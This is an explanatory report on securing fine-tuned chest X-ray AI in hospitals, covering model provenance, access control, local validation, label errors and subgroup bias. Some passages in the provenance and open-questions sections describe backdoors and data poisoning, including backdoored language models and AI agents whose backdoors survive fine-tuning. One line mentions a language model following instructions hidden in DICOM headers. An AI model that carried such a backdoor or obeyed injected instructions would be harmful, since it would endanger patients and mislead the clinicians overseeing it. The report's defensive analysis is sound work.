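# Security of fine-tuned chest X-ray AI in hospitals: model provenance and control of patient data

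## How a hospital adapts a chest X-ray model made by someone else

A chest X-ray model is software that estimates what a digital chest X-ray shows, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. Training one from scratch takes far more X-rays than most hospitals can prepare. Hospitals therefore tend to start with a pre-trained model, which a company or university has already trained on a large dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own X-rays. The hospital then relies on a model whose history it may not know, and fine-tuning puts copies of patient data in places where none existed before.

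The hospital takes the X-rays from its PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores medical images and sends them to the people who read them. Each X-ray is a file in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images. Besides the image, the file has a header that can include the patient's name and hospital number, the date, and the make of the X-ray machine. The model normally receives only the image, shrunk to a few hundred pixels on a side.

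The output depends on the type of model. An ordinary classifier returns a probability for each finding on a fixed list; *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) includes one with 18 labels. An image-and-text model measures how closely the X-ray matches a written phrase such as "pleural effusion". A report generator writes prose. In *Fine-Tuning Healthcare AI Models* (2025), a Microsoft employee posting as jamesonmerkow describes one such model, Microsoft's CXRReportGen. It takes the current X-ray, optionally with the previous one and the reason for the examination, and drafts findings that can each come with a box on the image.

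MedImageInsight, also from Microsoft, produces embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that similar images get similar lists. To get a diagnosis, someone must compare an image's embedding with others or build a classifier on top. Codella, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedImageInsight*, see the confidence scores that come with these classifications as an advantage, because the user can choose the score threshold for flagging disease. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

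### What pre-training supplies and what it leaves out

Pre-training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that MedImageInsight, a downloadable model, was pre-trained on about 500,000 chest films paired with text or labels, plus 3.3 million samples from other kinds of imaging. Models like this, built to be adapted to many tasks, are called foundation models. Pre-training on chest films can improve the fine-tuned model. In *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (2026), a small model pre-trained on chest films and then fine-tuned beat a combination of five models pre-trained on everyday photographs, and it ran in about an eighth of the time.

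Hospitals differ in their machines, patients and reporting habits. Saiviroonporn, Tongdee and Wongveerasin, in *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, found that a model trained elsewhere on general patients performed poorly on local intensive-care films. Training on local films would help, and a hospital has plenty of them, but it lacks labels for them.

A project at a teaching hospital in Nepal shows how much work good labels take. *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Offline CNN Framework Utilizing Multi-View Chest X-Rays* (Giri, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) describes how two radiologists reviewed every film for 14 findings and a third settled disagreements. Some findings were still too rare to train on. Calcification made up 0.38% of the dataset and the catch-all class "other lesion" 0.95%, and the finished model missed most of the "other lesion" cases.

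Hospitals use software to extract labels from the reports their radiologists have already written. Ilse and colleagues trace errors in these labels to disagreement between radiologists, mistakes in the original reports, and mistakes by the language model that extracts the labels. The accuracy of the labels also depends heavily on the software. In *From Bench to Bedside*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two labelling tools by F1, a score that falls with both missed findings and false alarms. For pneumonia, a standard tool scored 13 out of 100, and their own, which calls a DeepSeek language model, scored 99.

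### Three ways to adapt the model

The method that requires the least computation leaves the pre-trained model unchanged. The hospital runs each X-ray through the model once, saves the resulting embedding, and trains a small classifier to sort the embeddings into categories such as normal and abnormal.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. The computer repeatedly compares the model's answer for a film with the label and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Boya, Magalanadu and colleagues (2025), in *MedImageInsight for Thoracic Cavity Health Classification from Chest X-rays*, tried both methods on public films combined with hospital data from India and the UK. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal film above a random normal one. The best small classifier reached 0.828 and the fully fine-tuned model 0.888.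 Fine-tuning had an advantage in this comparison because the small classifiers trained on a sample of 10,000 images, while the fine-tuned model trained on the whole set, which included 18,000 normal films. At the thresholds used, the fine-tuned model caught fewer abnormal films (72%) than one of the simpler classifiers (77%).

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to reduce how many numbers training adjusts. If W is one layer's table of weights, LoRA keeps W fixed, trains two thin tables B and A whose product is the same size as W, and computes with W + BA. At rank 64, the setting Bai and colleagues chose, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers for a layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, instead of about a million. The thin tables are stored in a small separate file called an adapter.

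Prompt learning changes even less. An image-and-text model turns the film into one vector and the phrase into another, then scores how similar they are. The phrase enters the text half of the model as a row of vectors, roughly one per word. Prompt learning keeps all the weights fixed and adjusts some of these input vectors during training. In *Biomed-DPT* (2025), the vectors start as an ordinary template phrase but can no longer be read as English after training. *Pseudo-Prompt Generating in Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Multi-Label Medical Image Classification* (2024) describes a variant that trains a small network to produce the prompts. The test data included 7,357 films from a district hospital in Hangzhou.

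| Method | What the hospital needs | What it holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on fixed outputs | Embeddings, from its own copy or from a supplier | A small classifier and a store of embeddings |
| Fine-tuning all weights | The weights, or a supplier that trains for it | A complete new model, or only the right to query one |
| LoRA | The same | An adapter, which works only with the matching base model |
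| Prompt learning | Normally the weights, since training has to pass corrections back through the model | A tiny file of vectors, useless without the exact model |

Whether a hospital gets the model's weights depends on the vendor's commercial terms. In Microsoft's *Health and Life Sciences AI Frontiers*, customers can download the open versions of MedImageInsight and CXRReportGen, and are then responsible for hardware, monitoring and privacy compliance. The "premium" versions, in private preview since June 2026, stay on Microsoft's cloud, where customers can fine-tune them and pay per image. Microsoft promises to keep patient data in the customer's own area of that cloud and not to train its own models on it. Microsoft says neither version is intended for clinical use as supplied, and leaves any regulatory clearance to the customer.

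HOPPR, an American company, sells its chest radiography model only through a programming interface. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Releases New Chest Radiography Model* (2025) describes how customers send labelled X-rays, fine-tune yes-or-no classifiers and get back prediction scores. The first buyer was DeepHealth, owned by the imaging chain RadNet. HOPPR has since added a chest X-ray model from NVIDIA to its platform, according to *HOPPR AI Foundry for medical imaging adds NVIDIA open models* (2026), so a customer may be using a model that HOPPR did not make.

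A downloaded model stays the same, but the hospital has to secure it. If the hospital uses a model through an interface, the supplier secures it but can also change it. Microsoft advertises MedImageInsight Premium as "continuously retrained", and a hospital that built a classifier on earlier embeddings would want to know when the embeddings change. HOPPR offers version control with its newer chest model partly for this reason. An interface also limits repairs. Researchers who examined a proprietary chest model for bias, in RSNA's *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)*, could train classifiers on its outputs but could not correct the model itself.

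### How much local training helps

Several groups have measured how much fine-tuning on local X-rays helps, and they usually find a moderate gain. *Machine Learning Model for Chest Radiographs* (2023) took a set of networks trained on public X-rays, fine-tuned them on 4,510 local studies and tested them on 802 more. Accuracy rose overall, and significantly for six of 14 findings. The test used radiologists' reports as the answer key, so it measured agreement with those reports, including their errors.

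At the University of California, San Diego, radiologists marked pneumonia pixel by pixel on 1,466 films, using same-day CT scans as a guide. Ridley reports in *Radiologists boost AI severity quantification of COVID-19* that, with these annotations, AUC rose from 0.756 to 0.841 on the hospital's own films but only from 0.864 to 0.876 on films from elsewhere.

In the largest experiment, Ilse and colleagues from the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft continued the pre-training of two open models on up to 3.5 million Mayo films. MedImageInsight beat its downloaded version on Mayo's patients after training on 30,000 films, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000. With all 3.5 million, MedImageInsight's average precision across findings rose from 50.3 to 52.8, and for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from 76.8 to 81.6. RAD-DINO's score on a public dataset from elsewhere fell from 60.2 to 57.7 after the same training.

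A hospital that checks only a model's overall score can also miss worse performance on particular conditions in its own films. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a general image-and-text model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, first on public films and then on 5,267 films from 27 Chinese hospitals. The second stage raised the overall F1 on local films from 46.0 to 56.2, but F1 fell from 36.0 to 26.8 for pneumothorax and from 35.9 to 22.3 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Only 58 of the test films showed a pneumothorax, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

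A later version was used with 296 patients. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, found that junior radiologists who worked from its drafts took 121 seconds per report instead of 148, and that experts rated their reports slightly higher. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the local films contributed.

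### Provenance, access control and assurance

Provenance is the documented origin and history of a model, its training data and every change to them. Even a large supplier's documentation can be inconsistent. Microsoft's research page describes CxrReportGen Premium as a BiomedCLIP image encoder joined to the language model Phi-3-Mini, but the catalogue card for version 2, Microsoft's *CxrReportGen-Premium*, names a different base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The research page also lists about 160,000 examinations from 67,000 patients as the fine-tuning data and reports percentage gains on a proprietary test set. The blog post by jamesonmerkow gives the same counts and percentage gains for PadChest, a public dataset. These differences may have a simple explanation, such as a page that was not updated for a new version, but a buyer who needs to know what the product contains still has to ask.

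Open weights do not guarantee that the training data is also public, because a developer can release either one without the other. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists Ray-DINO, a chest model whose training X-rays are available but whose weights are not.

Access control means the rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may read, change or copy data and models. It protects confidentiality by limiting who can read them, and integrity by limiting who can change them. Either can easily fail without the other. For example, a tampered copy of a public dataset can damage every model trained on it, even though the data was never confidential. Someone who steals a copy of a hospital's archive breaches confidentiality but may leave the original images unchanged.

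Assurance is evidence that justifies confidence that a system is safe and secure enough for its use. A test result applies only to the particular set of weights that was tested, so it is worth little if nobody recorded which file that was, or if twenty people could have replaced the file since.

### A hospital with 20,000 films

A hospital whose radiologists are behind on chest X-rays might want software to move the urgent ones to the top of the reading list. It could download an open model, export 20,000 X-rays from its image archive (PACS), take labels from the radiology reports, and fine-tune the model on the labeled images. It would then sort the reading list by the model's score.

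A data scientist in the radiology department opens an account on a public model library and downloads the model's weights to a workstation. The hospital can lose track of the model's provenance within the first hour. The same model may circulate in several forms (Microsoft, for example, publishes *MedImageInsight-onnx*, a converted copy that runs faster), and once the file has been renamed "chest_final", the hospital can trace it only if someone recorded its source, version and digital fingerprint. Anyone who can write to the folder where the weights are saved can also replace the file.

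Next, the PACS administrator sets up a service account, a login for a program, to pull the films. This account can often search the entire archive, although the project needs only 20,000 films. The films are copied to a research file server, where the people with access may be students and contractors who have no PACS login. It is sensible to remove identities first. The Mayo team converted its DICOM files to plain images, covered text and facial features with white boxes, and discarded about 6% as blanks, non-chest films and other outliers. Conversion protects patients but loses provenance, because it drops the header that records the date and the machine. A hospital that wants to trace an odd film back to its source must keep a table linking new file names to hospital numbers, and anyone who can read that table can re-identify the whole set.

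The reports leave by a second route, from the reporting system, as free text that may name patients and doctors. The Mayo team used GPT-4o to clean its reports. If the example hospital sends its reports to a language model run by another company, that company will also have the text. The hospital gets back a spreadsheet with 20,000 rows of ones and zeros. Once stripped of identifiers, the spreadsheet holds little worth stealing, but it is probably the easiest part of the chain to corrupt. Someone who flips a few hundred cells changes what the X-ray model learns, while every image still looks right.

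Training may need more computing power than the department has, so the data scientist rents a cloud machine and copies the films there. Each run produces saved weights and logs. A run can take little time and hardware; the local stage for Bai and colleagues took about an hour on four consumer graphics cards. After a month there may be thirty versions of the model, and the only record of which version used which spreadsheet may be one person's memory.

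The IT department then installs the chosen version on a server that receives each new chest film from the PACS and returns a score. Giri and colleagues connected their model to the hospital's PACS in much this way and tested it in a silent trial on 100 anonymised studies. In daily use, the server's account can read every new chest film and write to the reading list. An intruder who takes over that account gains access to patients' films and could delay the diagnosis of a collapsed lung by moving the film to the bottom of the list. The intruder might not even need to change the main model, because the server software for CxrReportGen Premium loads an adapter from whatever location is given in a single setting.

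The data scientist then takes a job elsewhere. The export folder, cloud disk and linking table remain, and the export account keeps working until someone remembers to close it.

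## Three views of where the main danger lies

After the data scientist leaves, the hospital still orders its reading list by the scores of a model it cannot trace, and the export account still works. Suppose the hospital can spare one person for a month to deal with this. Specialists disagree about where that person should start. Some would find out where the model came from, others would close the account and secure the copies of patient data, and others would test the model on the hospital's own patients.

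### Provenance first

The case for starting with provenance is that someone could plant a fault in the model before the hospital gets it. The usual example is a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. An attacker can create a backdoor by altering some of the training images or labels, which is called data poisoning.

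A hospital's usual tests measure clean accuracy (accuracy on images without a trigger), and a well-made backdoor barely affects it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language model with a backdoor scored 91.55% on a new task after fine-tuning, while one fine-tuned from a clean base scored 91.68%, a difference too small to notice. People who put provenance first conclude that the hospital has to know who made the model and what they trained it on.

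*BAPLe++* (2026) describes two ways for a backdoor to reach a hospital that uses prompt learning. The hospital might send labelled images to a service provider, which trains and returns a prompt containing a backdoor. Or an attacker might post such prompts on a public library like Hugging Face for hospitals to download. The model's weights stay the same in both cases, so comparing them with the publisher's would not reveal the backdoor. A useful provenance record therefore has to cover prompts and adapters as well as the base model.

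The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, studied a case much like the example hospital's in *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023). In that case, a radiology practice downloads a pre-trained model from a large technology company and retrains its last layers to detect osteoporosis on X-rays. ENISA rates the need for integrity and confidentiality as critical, but the need for availability as low, because radiologists can read the films themselves if the system is down for a few days. It lists unsafe models among the weaknesses that can lead to poisoning, and gives transfer learning (reusing a pre-trained model) as the example.

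ENISA shares only part of the provenance view, though. None of the 29 controls in its summary explicitly covers unsafe pre-trained models. Its example of poisoning is a radiologist who deliberately mislabels images, perhaps out of prejudice or fear of losing work to AI, or because a competing practice paid for it. Many of its controls are ordinary security measures, such as access rights, stronger logins and logs.

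ENISA recommends a test for poisoning, STRIP, which lays other images over an input and checks whether the model's answer changes. The answer should normally change as the image gets harder to recognise, but a trigger tends to keep it the same. The test only works on images that contain the trigger. If the backdoor arrived with the downloaded model, the hospital's own X-rays probably contain no trigger, so the test would not detect the backdoor.

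Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno argues that a poisoned model is an order of magnitude more expensive to fix than ordinary software, because a supplier can patch software but the model must be retrained from scratch, reinstalled and revalidated. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports this from a panel at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology. It also describes proposed remedies, such as provenance records and a bill of materials for AI, which is a machine-readable list of the software, models and datasets in a product. The example hospital would have less to do than Cuocolo suggests if it could find a clean copy of the base model. It would only have to repeat the local fine-tuning, which is quick, and then the testing, which takes much longer.

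Someone who puts provenance first would spend the month tracing "chest_final". They would compare its digital fingerprint with those of the published versions, ask the supplier about the training data, and work out which spreadsheet of labels was used for each of the thirty local versions. If the fingerprint matched no published version, they would download a documented copy and fine-tune again.

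Supporters of this work acknowledge that a good record shows who published a model but not whether the publisher unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Large training sets come from many institutions, and MedicalExpo e-Magazine, also covering the congress, reported that it is "impossible to check every source of data before training the model". Hospitals cannot check every source either. But if someone later discovers that a dataset or model is bad, a hospital with good records can find out within minutes whether it is affected.

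### Access control first

In March 2021 someone at Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the public health service, clicked on an email. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, struck its hospitals eight weeks later. Brendan Kelly, a trainee radiologist in Dublin, had no access to research data for more than 16 weeks. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI specialists strive to minimize cybersecurity risks*, Kelly used the time to study security with Conor Quinn, a consultant who helps organisations respond to attacks.

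In *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023) review what a radiology department should do before starting an AI project. They mostly recommend standard security measures that banks also use. They advise hospitals to encrypt data, require a second proof of identity at login, log what users do, and keep track of old software that no longer gets security fixes, such as Windows 7. They also recommend dividing the network into sections so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest.

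Some of the advice is specific to medical data. HL7 version 3, a standard for exchanging text between hospital systems, does not encrypt data itself, so a hospital that exports radiology reports to get labels needs to check that other software encrypts them. Kelly and colleagues also warn that removing names from medical images can leave other identifying details in the metadata.

The main American guidance takes a similar view. *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) is a joint white paper for two professional bodies, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It replaces a 2019 document on the privacy and security of electronic medical information. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* lists its safeguards, which include firewalls,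 encryption, backups, disabling unused ports and allowing only approved applications to run. The white paper also advises hospitals to set up teams to respond to attacks and to rehearse their response.

This emphasis exists because most successful attacks exploit human behaviour, according to the white paper as summarised in Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance*. Reza Forghani and three of his co-authors made the same case at SIIM's 2026 meeting. Forghani warned of stolen passwords combined with clever phishing (messages that trick staff into letting an attacker in), and of USB drives and image discs that can carry malicious software into a hospital.

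Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), which covered the meeting, cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at healthcare organisations in 2025, the most of any critical infrastructure sector. Those numbers cover healthcare as a whole, and Po-Hao Chen, the white paper's lead author, said there are no published data on successful attacks on hospital radiology departments specifically. Chen also said such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, a claim that is hard to establish without those data.

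Access control also makes some backdoors harder to use. *BAPLe++* assumes that the attacker can put the trigger on an image when the model is in use. For a chest X-ray, that could mean getting into the X-ray machine, the PACS or the server between them, and someone who can do that has easier ways to cause harm. Access control does not help if the trigger already occurs on films, such as a certain style of side marker, since the attacker would then need no access to these systems.

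Kelly and colleagues only partly share the view that access control comes first. They also warn that an attacker could corrupt the labels, and that a project built on many open-source libraries may contain code its developers do not know about. By 2026 Kelly was warning that a language model might read and follow instructions hidden in DICOM headers, but still described someone clicking on an email by mistake as the most common way for attackers to get in.

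Hardner (2026) reports in *Mitigating Cyber Risk* that the white paper also treats AI as a source of risk, because an outside cloud or AI service could become a single point of failure if nobody actively manages it. Hardner adds that this does not make modern systems less secure.

Someone who puts access control first would close the export account on the first morning. They would then search for every copy of the 20,000 films, delete what the hospital no longer needs, and move the table linking file names to patients where only two or three people can open it. They would limit the scoring server's account to reading new films and reordering the reading list. They would spend the rest of the month on two-step logins, backups and a rehearsal of a day without the model, but nothing done that month would test whether the model works well.

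### Local validation first

Researchers often test a model on data from a hospital that did not supply its training data, which is called external validation. A model that passes on one or a few datasets tends to be considered reliable everywhere. The two-page *Nature Medicine* letter *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that this reputation is undeserved. Researchers often choose test data because it is available, and the patients in it may be very different from those who will eventually depend on the model. Patients and equipment also change, so a good result can go out of date.

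Their best example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would wonder how, because the patients and their care differ so much. They also mention a sepsis model from Epic, which makes hospital record software. After criticism of the model's local performance, Epic said it would fine-tune the model to each hospital's patients.

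These examples apply only partly to X-rays. The argument is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital works, but a chest X-ray model normally receives only an image. Images also differ between hospitals and wards, however, as with the intensive-care films that Saiviroonporn and colleagues studied.

Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The hospital first runs the model on past cases, then in silent mode, where the software records its answers on new patients but staff do not see them. The hospital compares those answers with what the patients turned out to have, fine-tunes the model on the data from the silent period, and continues to monitor it in use. Monitoring should also cover what doctors do with the output, because two departments can respond differently to the same score.

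Fine-tuning the model after the silent run changes its weights, so the hospital switches on a different model from the one it tested. A second silent run would fix this small problem but take more time.

The letter seems to have drawn no direct published reply. The closest thing to a counterproposal is *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), which appeared eight months earlier and which Youssef and colleagues cite. Van Calster and colleagues start from the same facts, that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, and conclude that hospitals should expect performance to vary too. But they want more and better validation studies, together with monitoring and updating, while Youssef and colleagues would replace external validation altogether.

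Van Calster and colleagues have the stronger argument for rare findings. If the example hospital takes 3,000 chest films in a month and 1% show a collapsed lung, a one-month silent run will include 30 such films. If the model catches 24 of them, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. Studies that combine data from several hospitals can narrow this range and measure how much the rate differs between hospitals.

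Someone who puts local validation first would still spend the month on a silent run. The model would score each new film, but radiologists would read the films in the usual order. At the end, the hospital could see which urgent films the model would have moved up or down the reading list. It could also compare the results by machine and by ward, and decide how often to repeat the test.

Youssef and colleagues do not discuss attackers or where a model came from. A silent run would reveal that a model works badly on local patients, whatever the cause, even if the model is well documented. It would reveal a backdoor only if that month's X-rays happened to contain the trigger.

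### Combining the views

People who hold these views mostly see them as compatible. The ACR, which endorsed the cybersecurity white paper, also runs Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor how their AI performs. In 2026 the ACR's council approved a separate ACR-SIIM practice parameter for imaging AI, according to The ICE Community. ENISA recommends routine evaluation of the model alongside its security controls.

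Closing an account and recording a file's fingerprint might take only a morning. It makes sense to do both before a silent run, so that the hospital knows which file the results belong to. The hospital could then trace the model's history during the run.

However, the views conflict over patient data. Local validation needs a steady supply of recent films with reliable diagnoses, so the hospital would have to keep or replace the export account that a security specialist wants to close. ENISA points out a similar trade-off in training. A larger dataset is harder to poison, because an attacker has to alter more of it, but it also gives a thief more to steal. ENISA suggests that a hospital could keep training data for two years, which would limit how much a thief could steal but also how far back anyone could investigate a fault.

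### Where the views part

How a hospital should divide its effort depends on several questions of fact and one of law.

The most technical question is whether a backdoor planted in a model survives fine-tuning. If a hospital's own training reliably removes backdoors, the model's origin matters less. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which is about pre-trained image models, cites conflicting research on this, including the 2022 paper "Fine-tuning is all you need to mitigate backdoor attacks". More recent work outside imaging is less encouraging. The attack in *MetaBackdoor* still succeeded about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that backdoors in AI agents survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data.

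Undocumented training data might do harm even when nobody attacks the model. If it does, a hospital has reason to investigate a model's origin even if it thinks sabotage is far-fetched. Youssef and colleagues could answer that a local test will show the harm, whatever its cause, but it will do so only if it includes enough of the patients whom the model fails.

Adaptation may also expose the hospital's own patients. Most access controls protect the films, the reports and the linking table, but information about patients might also be recoverable from the fine-tuned model. Cuocolo warned at the 2026 congress that carefully chosen prompts can make an image-generating model reproduce its training images, with no need to break into a database. Kelly favours federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging weights without sharing films. This protects patients less if the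 weights reveal information about them, so it matters a great deal to Kelly whether ordinary chest X-ray classifiers can also leak their training data.

People also weigh past failures differently. Supporters of access control point to known breaches and ransomware attacks. Supporters of provenance can reply that backdoors are designed to go unnoticed, so the absence of known cases proves little. This is a fair point, but it would be equally true if nobody had ever attacked a hospital this way. A hospital that can spare only one employee for this work has to give some weight to what has already happened elsewhere.

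The sources disagree more directly about what local tests can find. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a hospital may discover corrupted labels when it evaluates its model. The attacker in *BAPLe++* aims to make a tampered model pass that kind of evaluation. Both sources could be right, since careful tampering may not lower accuracy as crude tampering does, but a hospital needs to know which kinds of fault its tests would miss.

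The legal question is who is responsible for the result. In ENISA's scenario, the technology company supplies the model, while the radiology practice controls the patient data and must justify how it uses them. Device law also raises the question of whether a hospital that changes a model takes on the duties of a manufacturer, the party legally responsible for a device's design and safety. People disagree about how far regulators should go. The proposal from Youssef and colleagues makes this more pressing because it would have every hospital fine-tune its own version.

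## Harm from undocumented training data when nobody attacks

During training, a model's weights shift towards whatever in the films best predicts the labels. This may be a sign of disease, or something that merely tends to appear with the label, such as the lettering one hospital prints in the corner of its films. Researchers call the second kind of cue a shortcut. It works on films that resemble the training data and fails on others. A shortcut can form without anyone planting it, and a hospital that downloads the model gets the shortcut too.

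### Labels and repeated patients

The software that extracts labels from radiology reports can follow crude rules. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* how they labelled films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program on those to label the rest. Hernias were too rare for this, so they counted every report containing the word "hernia" as positive. Taken literally, that rule also counts "no hernia". This did not matter for their pneumonia study, but anyone who later received only the table of labels would not know about the rule.

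Software can also extract a label correctly and still give the model wrong training data. *In the Picture*, a review of medical imaging datasets by Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025), notes that "opacity" means different things in different countries and that the label "no finding" often belongs to follow-up films. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last film, so the software records no disease even though the patient is ill.

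If films of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, a model's test score can be misleadingly high, because the films look alike and the model can score well partly by recognising the patient. Zech and colleagues put all of each patient's films in the same set for two of their three sources. The third had no patient identifiers, so they trained no pneumonia model on it and used all its films for testing.

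### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

The study by Zech and colleagues is old but still clearly demonstrates what mixed sources can do. They gathered 158,323 chest films: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a standard image network pre-trained on everyday photographs, to detect pneumonia on films from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. Then they tested each version on new films from its own source and from elsewhere.

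| Fine-tuned on | AUC on new films from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The score fell in all five comparisons, though two of the drops in Indiana could have been chance, since only 39 films there showed pneumonia.

The model's score of 0.931 on the combined films greatly overstates how well it detects pneumonia. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, about the same as the models trained on one source. The combined score was higher because the model could tell the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of films had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so a model that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film would score 0.861. A network trained to identify the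 source was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on films from Indiana as on films from the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the model scored higher on films from the training hospitals but not on films from Indiana.

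Newer models have similar weaknesses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) covers ten foundation models for microscope slides. The embeddings of all ten strongly reflected which medical centre a slide came from, and classifiers built on them tended to confuse different cancers from the same centre.

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested how well six image-and-text models, including MedImageInsight, found a collapsed lung in patients with and without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. Five of the six did better when there was a drain. Relying on the drain would be an especially bad shortcut for the example hospital, because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while the patient who should move to the top of the reading list does not have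 one yet.

### A foundation model that outsiders could only query

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined a proprietary chest X-ray model for differences between patient groups. Its developers had pre-trained the model on everyday images and then on more than 800,000 chest films from India and the United States, using labels that software had extracted from reports. Outsiders could submit a film and receive an embedding, but could not download the weights.

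For the test, Glocker and colleagues took 127,118 films of 42,884 patients from CheXpert, a public dataset. They trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the model's embeddings. The baseline was a DenseNet-121 pre-trained on photographs and then fine-tuned on the same CheXpert films. They resampled the test films to correct for differences between groups in size, age and rates of disease. For each model, they chose one threshold that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%, and scored each group by its detection rate minus its false-positive rate.

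All three classifiers did worse than the baseline and had larger gaps between groups. Compared with each model's average across groups, the score for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women, and the score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The classifiers correctly recognised 73% to 76% of women's films with no finding and 81% to 83% of men's, compared with 78% and 82% for the baseline.

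Glocker and colleagues also checked whether patients' sex and race affected the embeddings themselves. They compared pairs of groups along the three directions that mainly separated healthy films from diseased ones. The groups differed significantly in ten of twelve comparisons for the proprietary model and in four of twelve for the baseline.

The comparison was not quite fair to the proprietary model, because its weights stayed fixed while all the baseline's weights were adjusted to CheXpert. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap, but they could not measure how much because they could not fine-tune the proprietary model. They also could not trace the cause of the racial differences. More than 700,000 of the training films reportedly came from India, which might have contributed, but the researchers knew too little about the patients to tell.

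Publishing the weights would have solved only the first of these problems. For the second, a list of training images can be more useful. The developers of RAD-DINO released such a list, and Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) used it in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* to find that RAD-DINO had been trained on 114,625 of their 125,992 chest test films. They repeated part of their analysis without RAD-DINO.

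### What later studies changed

The same study by Lotfinia and colleagues gives the strongest reason to doubt that pre-training caused the racial gaps. Such gaps can arise in two ways. A model can be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in one group. Or it can do this equally well in each group but give one group higher scores overall, so that at a shared threshold that group gets more false positives but fewer missed cases.

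Lotfinia and colleagues trained 117 chest classifiers on the fixed embeddings of nine public models. No classifier showed a significant racial difference in AUC, which measures how well it ranks films with a finding above films without it, in either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But false-positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 films without the finding.

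The researchers found the same pattern when they did the pre-training themselves, even on data with equal numbers from each racial group. They also found it with a network with random weights, which had not learned from any films. This makes it unlikely that the gap is inherited from pre-training. It presumably comes from the films and labels used to train the classifiers, or from differences between the groups in how ill they are and how staff X-ray them.

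Some results from Glocker and colleagues fit this explanation. For "no finding", women's AUC was about 0.02 lower than men's with every model, including the baseline. The proprietary model had a larger gap only when the same threshold was used for all patients.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test a fix. The example hospital has no threshold to adjust, because it sorts its reading list by score. If one group's scores are too high, its healthy patients can move ahead of sick patients from another group, even if the model ranks patients correctly within each group.

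*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley, Glocker and colleagues, 2026) weakens another part of the original case. It tested three kinds of classifier built on RAD-DINO and found that how well race could be predicted from a classifier did not track the size of its gaps in diagnosis. Race was hardest to predict from classifiers that used only the model's early layers, yet these had some of the largest gaps. Traces of race or sex in a model's embeddings are therefore a reason for a hospital to test the model's diagnoses, but do not show that the diagnoses are faulty.

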